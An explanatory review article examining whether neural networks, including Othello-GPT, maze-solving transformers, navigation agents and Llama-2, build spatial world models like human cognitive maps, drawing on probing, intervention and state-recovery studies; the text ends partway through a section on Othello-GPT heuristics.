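# Whether AI systems model physical space differently from people, and what that means for predicting their actions

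## What it means to have a model of space, and to differ from the human one

A model of space is a navigator's internal representation of where things are and how one place leads to another. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about the form it takes in rats and people. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, since many AI systems answer questions about places, play board games or steer machines through rooms. Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that training adjusts rather than from hand-written rules. Any model of space they have comes from examples such as game transcripts, written directions and recordings of movement.

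Good performance in a space does not guarantee a human-like model of it. Researchers disagree about what networks learn instead, and commonly cited examples include a small network trained on transcripts of Othello games and another trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The question matters for prediction because anyone who guesses a machine's next move by asking what they would do in its place assumes that its model of the space resembles their own.

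### What counts as a world model

People use the term "world model" loosely enough that they can argue for an hour without disagreeing about anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to pin it down, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their illustration. The world is a living room. A camera turns the room into an input, and the network turns the input into motor commands. On the way it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. The network contains a world model, here the robot's position on a simple floor plan, if some function can read that position from the activations and get the same answer as someone who looked at the room itself. In symbols,

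g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where w is the condition of the room, α the camera, f₁ the first part of the network, g the function that reads the activations, and φ the step from the real room to the floor plan. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

The function g is a *probe*, which is a simple, usually linear predictor that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. It has to be simple because a complicated enough g could work out the position from a raw camera picture by itself, and its success would not show that the network had done so. Li and colleagues add two checks: an equally simple function should fail to read the quantity directly from the input, and it should also fail to read it from the output. The input check is easy to fail because counts of which words occur near which others already contain rough geographic information. A probe that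 finds geography inside a language model therefore does not by itself show that the network worked anything out.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Given enough activations, a linear probe can detect some aspect of the world that plays no part in the output. Testing for use requires an *intervention*, in which researchers deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as expected. For the vacuum cleaner, they would overwrite the activations so that the probe reads "beside the sofa", then check whether the wheels turn as they would there. Li and colleagues describe a real case involving a network that learned to write product reviews one character at a time. Its reviews came out negative when researchers held a single unit at zero and positive when they held it at one.

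Under this definition, accurate behaviour alone does little to show that a system has a model. A table listing every move sequence in tic-tac-toe and the resulting board would never be wrong, but it would be strange to call it a model of the game.

Li and colleagues' criteria cover how a system represents its current situation. They deliberately leave out the consequences of actions, which prediction also requires. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) makes those consequences central. It defines a world model as states of the environment that the agent cannot observe directly, plus a transition model of how those states change when the agent acts. We can combine the two accounts and define a *world model* as an internal structure that tracks the state of an environment and how it changes, and that the system uses to produce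 its outputs. The *state* is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the current position and the layout. The *spatial map* is the part of the world model that covers where things are and what connects to what.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that a system represents before carrying it out. In Pezzulo and colleagues' terms, an agent with a world model can plan by working out which actions would link the current state to a desired one. An agent can have a policy without a plan, and it may not even need a map. *How Should Robots Think about Space?* (Davis, 2015) gives the example of a robot that grates cheese. A fixed set of rules linking what it senses to what it does may well be enough for the task. But if the table is tilted or the holes are clogged, the robot has to adapt, which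 presumably takes some grasp of the grater's geometry. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, acts largely by rules of this kind. On Pezzulo and colleagues' account, its nervous system mostly represents the worm's own repertoire of movements rather than the world around it.

In the definition from Li and colleagues, φ, the step from the real room to the floor plan, must also be simple, or anything would count as a model. But nobody can write down a real living room as mathematics, so one option they offer is to admit any φ that a person can describe and understand. This is sensible, but it biases the search. Researchers who probe only for quantities with human names will find either a human-looking model or nothing, and finding nothing might mean that the network has no model or that it has one in unfamiliar terms.

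An *ontology* is the set of objects and properties used to describe the world. Davis uses the word for the conception of the world that a programmer has in mind while building a program, and he argues that a robot's designers should generally have ordinary three-dimensional Euclidean space in mind. No programmer makes that choice for a network that learns for itself, so its ontology is whatever objects and properties it uses to describe the world. Davis conceded in 2015 that a learning program sometimes develops internal structures that match natural concepts, but only as a side effect, and that observers often cannot tell what the structures mean.

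### The human map is not a floor plan

Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, typically fire when an animal is at one particular spot. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, and a separate system tracks which way the head is pointing. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the grid cells as a coordinate system that the animal updates through its own movement. As an animal moves, hippocampal activity also represents positions ahead of it on paths it has not yet taken, which researchers associate with planning. These findings might suggest that people carry an accurate metric map of their surroundings.

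People can make systematic errors when judging direction. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people to show from memory the direction from one city to another by drawing a line on a circle with north at the top. Most put Reno east of San Diego, though it lies to the west. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the relation between two places explicitly only when both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state, and otherwise infer it from the units' relative positions. On this account, people place Reno east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California. Most people likewise put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, when it is well to the south. The effect also appeared with invented maps that people learned in the laboratory, so poor schooling does little to explain it.

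Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, collected more of these errors, some of them self-contradictory. Students judged an ordinary campus building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building, which cannot be true of any two points on a map. A majority of people wrongly placed Rome south of Philadelphia, apparently because they line Europe up with the United States. Tversky concluded that the pieces of spatial knowledge a person draws on may not fit together at all, and that "cognitive maps may be impossible figures." Krukar, Navas Medrano and Schwering (2023) note in *Route effects in city-based survey knowledge estimates* that she later preferred the term "cognitive collage", and add that many of the distortions follow consistent patterns. Someone who knows how a person's map is wrong can therefore still predict what that person will do.

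In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) had people learn a place that could not exist. Participants wore a headset and walked through a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres on a side, with eight objects in it. For 20 of them, the maze contained two "wormholes", invisible portals that moved them six or ten metres across the maze and turned them by 90 degrees. The views were matched so that the passage looked seamless. Another 19 people learned the same maze without wormholes.

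People learned the impossible maze about as easily as the ordinary one, needing 1.77 practice trials per object against 1.61, a difference well within chance. They took the short wormhole routes on 84 percent of the relevant trials. The maze then disappeared, and participants had to walk straight to where they remembered an object being. The ordinary group missed by about 4 degrees on average. The wormhole group missed by 37 degrees, always towards the place where the wormhole had seemed to put the object. A memory based entirely on the wormhole would have produced an error of 45 degrees. In a second experiment with 11 people, the bias was 42 degrees, and people reversed the order of neighbouring objects in about two thirds of cases. Nobody in the first experiment reported anything odd about the maze, and one person in the second mentioned "wrinkles". When asked to draw the place, people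 in the first experiment sketched ordinary maps with no crossing paths, although any flat drawing of that maze must have crossings.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people hold a labelled graph, a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction. No common coordinate system keeps these lengths and angles consistent with one another. The graph contains more information than a bare list of connections, which would not let anyone aim a shortcut, but less than a Euclidean map. The numbers of participants are small (ten people took the shortcut test in the first experiment's wormhole maze), and those who could not learn the maze in time dropped out. However, the effect is large and appeared again in the second experiment. It remains possible that people instead hold a single flat map distorted by experience, but that would also mean they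 lack an accurate floor plan.

### Comparing the layout, the human map and the system's map

Any claim that a machine models space "differently" thus involves the true layout, the human map of it, and the system's map. Comparing the system's map with the true layout shows whether the system is right about the world, while comparing it with the human map shows whether the system is like us. The system's map can match one without matching the other.

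Language models have misjudged directions between cities in the same way people do. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, all long since superseded, on 14 questions about these directions, asking each question ten times. Half the questions were like the one about San Diego and Reno, where the positions of the larger regions suggest the wrong answer. GPT-4 got 33 percent of those right and 86 percent of the rest. All three models were wrong every time about Rome and Philadelphia. The set of questions is tiny, and some of the misleading ones were also hard for another reason. Toronto, for example, lies only four degrees off due east of Portland, so choosing between "north-east" and "south-east" is close to guessing.

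The language models' answers showed the same error as people's, but that is weak evidence that the models have the same mental map. Fulman and colleagues assume that language models have no mental map at all and suggest that they inherit the error from text that people wrote. GPT-4 could print the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction from one to the other wrong.

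A small building can illustrate the possible differences. Rooms A, B and C run from west to east along the north side, with D, E and F directly south of them. Doors connect all adjoining rooms except B and E, which have a solid wall between them.

A system can have the layout wrong. For example, if its map lacks the wall between B and E, it will predict that getting from B to E takes one move, when it actually takes three. This is an error about the world whether or not people make it too.

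A system can represent a layout correctly but in different coordinates from a person's. A person with a plan of the building thinks of C as the north-east corner, while the system, standing in A and facing east, represents C as "two rooms ahead". When it turns to face south, C becomes "two rooms to the left". Every entry in its map changes with each turn, but the map stays correct. A probe for compass position might find nothing unless it also took account of which way the system was facing. The system makes errors when a task calls for someone else's viewpoint and it fails to convert. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a test of perspective taking and rotation on 43 vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The models showed a strong bias towards their own viewpoint, while people scored 91 percent on the test.

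A system can also merge places that a person keeps apart. It might treat rooms B and E as the same room because each has one door to the east and one to the west. This is *coarsening*, treating several different states as one because they call for the same output. The system will make no mistakes from this merger if it only has to list the exits of the room it is in, but it will make mistakes if it has to look two moves ahead, because "east, then south" is possible from B and impossible from E. Whether coarsening is an error therefore depends on the task, which makes it the hardest of these differences to spot from behaviour on a familiar task.

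Researchers dispute how common each difference is in real systems, and the answer may vary between networks. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small language models on grid worlds. One that learned from random wandering developed a map-like coordinate system, while those that learned to produce shortest routes developed a procedure that depended on the path so far. One view is that training tends to produce a map much like ours, with places and relations people would recognise. Another is that a system has no single map, only a patchwork of rules that work within the *training distribution*, the range of situations it was trained on, and may conflict outside it. A third is that the system has one coherent model of the space, but that this model is made of objects and properties people do not use.

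## The view that training produces a map much like ours

People who hold this view expect a network to learn a map like ours because tracking the state of the world is the easiest way to predict well. Suppose a network must name a legal next move in a board game after seeing only the moves so far. It can do this by keeping track of the board, because the current position contains everything about the past moves that still affects what is legal. There are far too many games to memorise, and loose correlations between moves would fail in unusual positions. The network is therefore expected to represent the board even if it is never explicitly trained to do so. That representation is expected to look familiar because people recognise the squares, walls and places that make up the state.

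Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, gave this argument a mathematical form. Their agent walks around a virtual world taking pictures, and a network has to predict the next picture from the earlier ones without ever receiving coordinates. The probability of the next picture is

P(Iₖ₊₁ | I₀…Iₖ) = ∫ P(x₀…xₖ | I₀…Iₖ) · P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) · P(Iₖ₊₁ | xₖ₊₁) dx

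where I stands for pictures, x for position and heading, and the integral runs over every possible path. To compute it, a network would estimate the path that produced the pictures so far, then where the agent goes next, then what it will see from there. A network that predicts this way needs something internal that does the job of x. The derivation doesn't prove that training finds this solution, because other computations might predict just as well, at least on familiar paths.

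Gornet and Thomson tested the idea in a circular corridor of five rooms, coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow in clockwise order. The two red rooms look identical. An autoencoder, a network that only compresses and reproduces the current picture, can do its task without distinguishing them, and it put both in the same place. The predicting network has to distinguish them to predict the next room, since one red room leads to green and the other to blue. A further network estimated the agent's position from the activations, with an average error of 0.07 grid units for the predicting network and 5.0 for the autoencoder. But the predicting network received a sequence of pictures and the autoencoder only one, which is never enough to tell identical rooms apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of memory.

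Gornet and Thomson also used a larger outdoor world, 40 by 65 units, built in the video game Minecraft. Position estimates there were off by about 5 units on average. Individual units in the network were active in compact patches covering about a tenth of the world, much like the firing fields of place cells. The method counted a unit as active only for the top tenth of its values, which partly explains the size of the patches but not their compactness. The patches mostly stayed in place when the trees were scattered elsewhere. The map is rough, though, and a linear decoder that compared the active units at two spots got the direction between them wrong by 31 degrees on average.

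### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for this view is a causal test in *Emergent World Representations*. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly give the current colour of each disc.

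The network was trained only on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the data did not include which squares were neighbours or that a board existed. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time on games that were not in its training data.

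They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. A slightly more complex nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time in the seventh of the network's eight layers. The same kind of probe was wrong 26 percent of the time on the untrained network, so its extra power alone doesn't explain the result. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that linear probes do work if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

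To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a game in progress and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. With the network and the probe both fixed, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, p for the probe, B′ for the altered board, L for the mismatch between the probe's output and B′, and α for the step size. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. In one example, the next layer restored the old disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards and let the network finish its prediction.

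If the altered position had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors over 1,000 test positions before the edit and 0.12 after it. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

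This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because the network's predictions followed the edited board even in positions that never occur, where it cannot have remembered the right answers. However, legality in Othello depends on exactly the facts that the probe looked for, so a human-looking board was especially likely to appear here. A second copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal choices 5 percent of the time, and the best nonlinear probe of its board was wrong 9 percent of the time. This copy had far less data and learned from players who were trying to win, and it is hard to say which difference made its board less clear.

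The result also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

### Mazes and unfamiliar houses

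In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) looked for a map in small networks that solve mazes written as text. Each prompt listed the connected pairs of cells in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network had to write out the shortest path. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each possible wall, and every probe read the activations at the marker just before the path.

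In their best network, the probes recovered the whole maze from that one point with over 90 percent accuracy, most clearly at the second of 12 layers. That figure is slightly inflated because the outer walls are always there. The prompt also includes every connection, so the network only had to gather this information in one place, whereas Othello-GPT had to work out the state of its board.

The network's behaviour only partly matched this map. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, it reached the target 99 percent of the time, but 16 percent of its paths broke the maze's rules, for example by going through walls. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, formed no clear linear map. It still reached the target in 87 percent of such mazes, though barely half of its paths were valid. Of the many networks tested, some did well without a map that the probes could find, but the very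 best had one. In the best network, the map became clearer during the stages of training when performance rose most sharply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map affects behaviour.

A navigating agent has no written description of its surroundings to copy. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to reach a point in a house, given its position relative to the start. The agents were "blind" in that they sensed only their own movement, so they could detect a wall only when a step forward did not move them as usual. Their networks had a general-purpose memory with no map-like parts, and training rewarded them only for approaching and reaching the target.

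The agents reached 95 percent of their targets in houses they had never entered. They scored 62.9 percent on a measure of efficiency that compares each route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. A hand-written wall-following rule scored 46 percent on the same measure, even though it was always told which way to turn. Agents without memory almost never reached their targets, and performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

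Wijmans and colleagues then let one agent reach its target, copied its final memory into a second agent, and had the second agent make the same trip from the start. The second agent scored 85 percent on efficiency, 22 points more than the first, and cut out the first agent's detours. Second agents that started with a blank memory scored about 13 points lower than those with a copied one, which is a fairer measure of what the copied memory added than the 22-point gap. The copied memory helped just as much on the return trip, which would be hard to explain if it held only a list of turns. Since the second agent was trained with copied memories, the experiment shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but it is weaker evidence of how the first agent used it.

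A separate decoder could also draw a rough plan of the open floor from an agent's memory. The drawn and real plans overlapped on 32.5 percent of the area they covered together, compared with 12.5 percent for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. Some of the drawing came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had travelled along one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor. Loops that had not helped the agent reach its target faded from its memory.

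Two of the results limit where the argument applies. An agent trained in a single house memorised its routes and failed every time in new houses. When Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in agents that had a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of them. They suspect that a map forms only when the task has no easier solution. If they are right, the premise that training finds the easiest way to predict or act is sometimes a reason to expect no map.

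### City coordinates in a language model

Real geography is the natural test for a language model trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places around the world to Llama-2 models, which newer systems have long since surpassed. They trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' activations. On names not used in training, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation in coordinates for the largest model and 88 percent for the smallest. More complex probes did barely better. For locations within New York City, many of them obscure, the largest model's figure dropped to 36 percent.

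A good probe score could be misleading. If the model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could still produce a decent world map by learning the countries' locations from its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by withholding one country at a time from the probe's training. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than the place being tested. This share was 7 percent when no country was withheld and 16 percent when the place's country was withheld, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The probe typically placed the withheld country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position.

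They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. The result is consistent with a coherent map, though possibly one in unfamiliar coordinates. They could not rule out a hierarchy of regional labels, and rough geographic information in word counts may account for part of the score.

They also found individual units in Llama-2 that responded to location. Switching one off made the model worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of phrases about, for instance, the continent's tallest volcanoes. This suggests the model uses some information about location, but the test is much cruder than the Othello edit. An equivalent test would move a city on the model's internal map and check whether its answers about distances and directions changed to match.

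The probe scores compare Llama-2 with the true layout of the world, so they don't directly measure how closely the model's map resembles people's. In the tests by Fulman and colleagues described earlier, Llama-2 wrongly put Rome south of Philadelphia every time, just as most people do. Probes can evidently recover a fairly accurate map from the model's activations even though its answers repeat a human mistake.

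### Whether different networks converge

If prediction pushes networks towards the structure of the world, networks trained on different data should develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images. It reports that more capable language and vision models had more similar activations when given matching captions and pictures.

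The way researchers measured similarity accounts for much of that trend, according to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks describe each input with more numbers, and with a limited set of inputs this raises the score on several standard measures even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recomputed the best match each time. They then gave credit only for similarity above a threshold that shuffled pairs rarely reach:

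calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score and τ the threshold.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall geometry and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for another measure, based on whether two models give each item the same ten nearest neighbours, stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items they placed near one another, but not in how far apart they placed them. For example, many models group pictures of cars together but can arrange the groups differently. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger said that models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally.

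More recent work suggests that the agreement is not purely local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour measure ignores distances while the usual global measures depend on them, so comparing the two confuses the effect of scale with the effect of using distances. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models' trees share. Models still agreed globally on this measure, and agreement generally grew with model size. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened at both the local and the global scale. Models thus seem to share a pattern of connections more than a geometry.

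This loosely resembles the labelled graph that Warren and colleagues attribute to people, in which the connections are more reliable than the distances and angles. But the similarity is only in form, since these comparisons mostly used pictures and captions, and nobody checked whether two models represent the same wall between the same two rooms.

The comparisons also did not include people. Models can agree because they learned from similar data with similar objectives, and they can share an error or an unfamiliar way of dividing up the world as easily as a correct and familiar one. The seven Othello networks would have been just as similar to one another if they had all used features no human player would recognise.

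## The view that there is no single map, only rules that work where they were learned

A program that knows nothing about a board can still make legal moves nearly all the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that ignores the game so far and gives every column a probability of one in seven will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because hardly any of them contain a full column.

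Researchers often judge networks by this kind of score, as they did with Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that gets the possible next moves exactly right in every position has recovered the whole structure of its world. But the Connect-4 example shows that a network can get them almost exactly right without recovering any of that structure.

Proponents of the patchwork view think something similar but less extreme happens in practice, because nothing in training forces a network's rules to fit together into one layout. Earlier AI systems often took such shortcuts. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes one that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to respond to particular pixel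 patterns and had no general concept of a paddle or a ball.

### Testing whether two routes lead to the same place

To detect a patchwork, Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states are different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be longer than one move, like the "east, then south" that separates rooms B and E in the six-room building. In cumulative Connect-4, Vafa and colleagues show two boards that four well-chosen moves can distinguish, although about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

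This suggests two tests. *Compression* checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and *distinction* checks whether it allows different continuations after routes to different places.

Let L(q) be the set of move sequences that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set of sequences that the model accepts after the moves s. A network gives almost every sequence some tiny probability, so "accepts" needs a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if the model gives each move in it a probability above 1 percent. The model has recovered its world if M(s) = L(q) whenever the moves s lead to state q.

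These sets are too large to compare in full, so the tests use the boundary between two states, Δ(q₁, q₂). This boundary contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ but, starting from q₂, become illegal only at the last move. The model's boundary, Δᴹ(s₁, s₂), is defined in the same way from the sequences it accepts after s₁ and after s₂.

For compression, s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, so the model's boundary should be empty. The pair scores 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For distinction, they lead to different states, and there are two scores:

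recall = |Δ(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |Δ(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Δᴹ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Δᴹ(s₁, s₂)|

The backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences between two places that the model captures. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real. Because the Connect-4 model treats all positions alike, it gets a perfect compression score but a recall of zero.

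### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the network had to predict the next direction. It never received coordinates or a list of streets.

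They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each on a different kind of route. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after adding random delays to imitate traffic. The third learned from 91 million random walks.

The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every next turn was legal, and 96 to 99 percent of complete routes were valid for pairs of places not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Linear probes could identify the current intersection from the activations, with accuracies of 0.91 for shortest routes, 0.92 for noisy ones and 0.99 for random walks.

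On the new tests, however, compression scores were 0.10 for the shortest-route network, 0.05 for the noisy-route network and 0.50 for the random-walk network. The first two networks also did badly on distinction, with recall of 0.20 and 0.24 and precision below 0.4. The random-walk network scored 0.99 or better on both recall and precision. It could tell different places apart, but for half the places tested, it allowed different continuations after two routes that ended there.

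Compression is a strict test. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other, and the pair failed if a single turn fell below the 1 percent threshold. Results for the random-walk network depend heavily on that threshold. At 0.01 percent, its compression score rose to 0.79 while both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above, which looks much more like a flawed map than no map. The other two networks still did poorly at every threshold the researchers tried. The length of the continuations also matters, since the random-walk network scored a perfect 1.00 on compression when the test covered only one turn.

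Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. They fixed the intersections at their real positions and had a program trace 6,400 generated routes. The program used real streets where it could, and when the network gave a turn that didn't exist, it invented the street that let the route continue longest. The map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

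A few random slips could ruin such a drawing even if the underlying map were sound. As a control, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real Manhattan. This rules out random slips as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a network that has the right map and loses track of its position, because that would produce errors that are not random.

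Detours showed what the scores mean in practice. At each turn there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving some valid way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
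| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of rides that long would meet one. About a third of the rides failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the rides that met one. The random-walk network did far better, though with a 75 percent chance of a detour at each turn, its success rate fell to 51 percent when the researchers always substituted the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

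People in the wormhole maze still knew which paths connected, whereas the networks trained on shortest routes made errors about which streets existed. Someone who had watched one of these networks give flawless directions all day would have had no reason to expect those errors.

When Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two original Othello networks, one network's results supported the earlier view. That network, trained on random legal games, scored 0.98 or better on every measure, and at least 96 percent of its games remained valid at every rate of detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only about one game in twenty remained valid with detours on 10 percent of moves. The board edits used the network trained on random games, so the best evidence for a map and for a patchwork comes largely from networks with different training.

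Language models showed a similar gap between solving a task and tracking its state. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models, all long since superseded, puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left exactly the same seating orders open, it often judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other.

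### What a network carries over to a new task

Compression and distinction test a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked instead at how networks learn something new in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when it extrapolates from little data. If a network has learned Othello in terms of the board, it should use the board to generalize new facts from one game to another.

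Their *inductive-bias probe* is an experiment rather than a probe of activations. The researchers give every state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, chosen at random. They train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences and record how it labels other sequences. Then they start again with new random labels, 100 times in all. No single answer is correct for states that the network hasn't seen labelled, but two sequences that end in the same state should always get the same label, and sequences that end in different states should often get different ones. In symbols, with m(x) for the label that the retrained network gives to sequence x,

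R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

The first measures whether the network respects states, and the second measures whether it distinguishes them. The reported scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In one very simple test world, a walker stands on a line of up to five positions and can step left, step right or stay put, but can't step off either end. Five types of network learned to predict the walker's moves, and on the five-position line all of them predicted only legal moves. Yet the transformer scored just 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. The best of the five, an older design called an LSTM that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the researchers added positions.

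In Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for treating games with different boards differently, while an untrained transformer that went through the same labelling exercise scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on 20 million games did not make the network more likely to sort games by their boards.

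Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks sorted games by their legal moves instead. This is a form of coarsening, since many different boards allow the same next moves. When they retrained a network to output the full board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They then computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, the score was 0.46 for pairs with the same moves and 0.63 for the rest. The gap appeared in all five types of network. It also appeared on the line, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves.

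The networks were thus more likely to confuse states that require the same output. But they did not merge such boards completely, which would have put the score for boards with the same moves close to zero instead of at 0.46. The Othello test also covered a narrow set of positions, because all its sequences were reorderings of the same ten opening moves.

In the same study, the researchers also retrained the networks on quantities that depend on the whole board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had already learned Othello got this right 96 percent of the time, against 75 percent for an untrained one. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even if it didn't use that knowledge when it had only 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in a network trained on planetary orbits, and conclude that such networks behave as if they develop separate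 rules for separate tasks.

### Rules inside Othello-GPT

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports local rules inside the Othello network trained on random games. One unit in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it misfires when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the mistake. Probes at successive layers showed the same pattern on a larger scale, as the network's representation of a square changed back and forth before it settled.

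Other units detected patterns of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and units tied to a single move in the fifth to seventh of the network's eight layers detected three quarters of them almost perfectly. "Clock" units responded mainly to how many moves had passed. Corner squares are never legal in the first few moves, so a rule that suppresses them early in the game works without using the state of the board.

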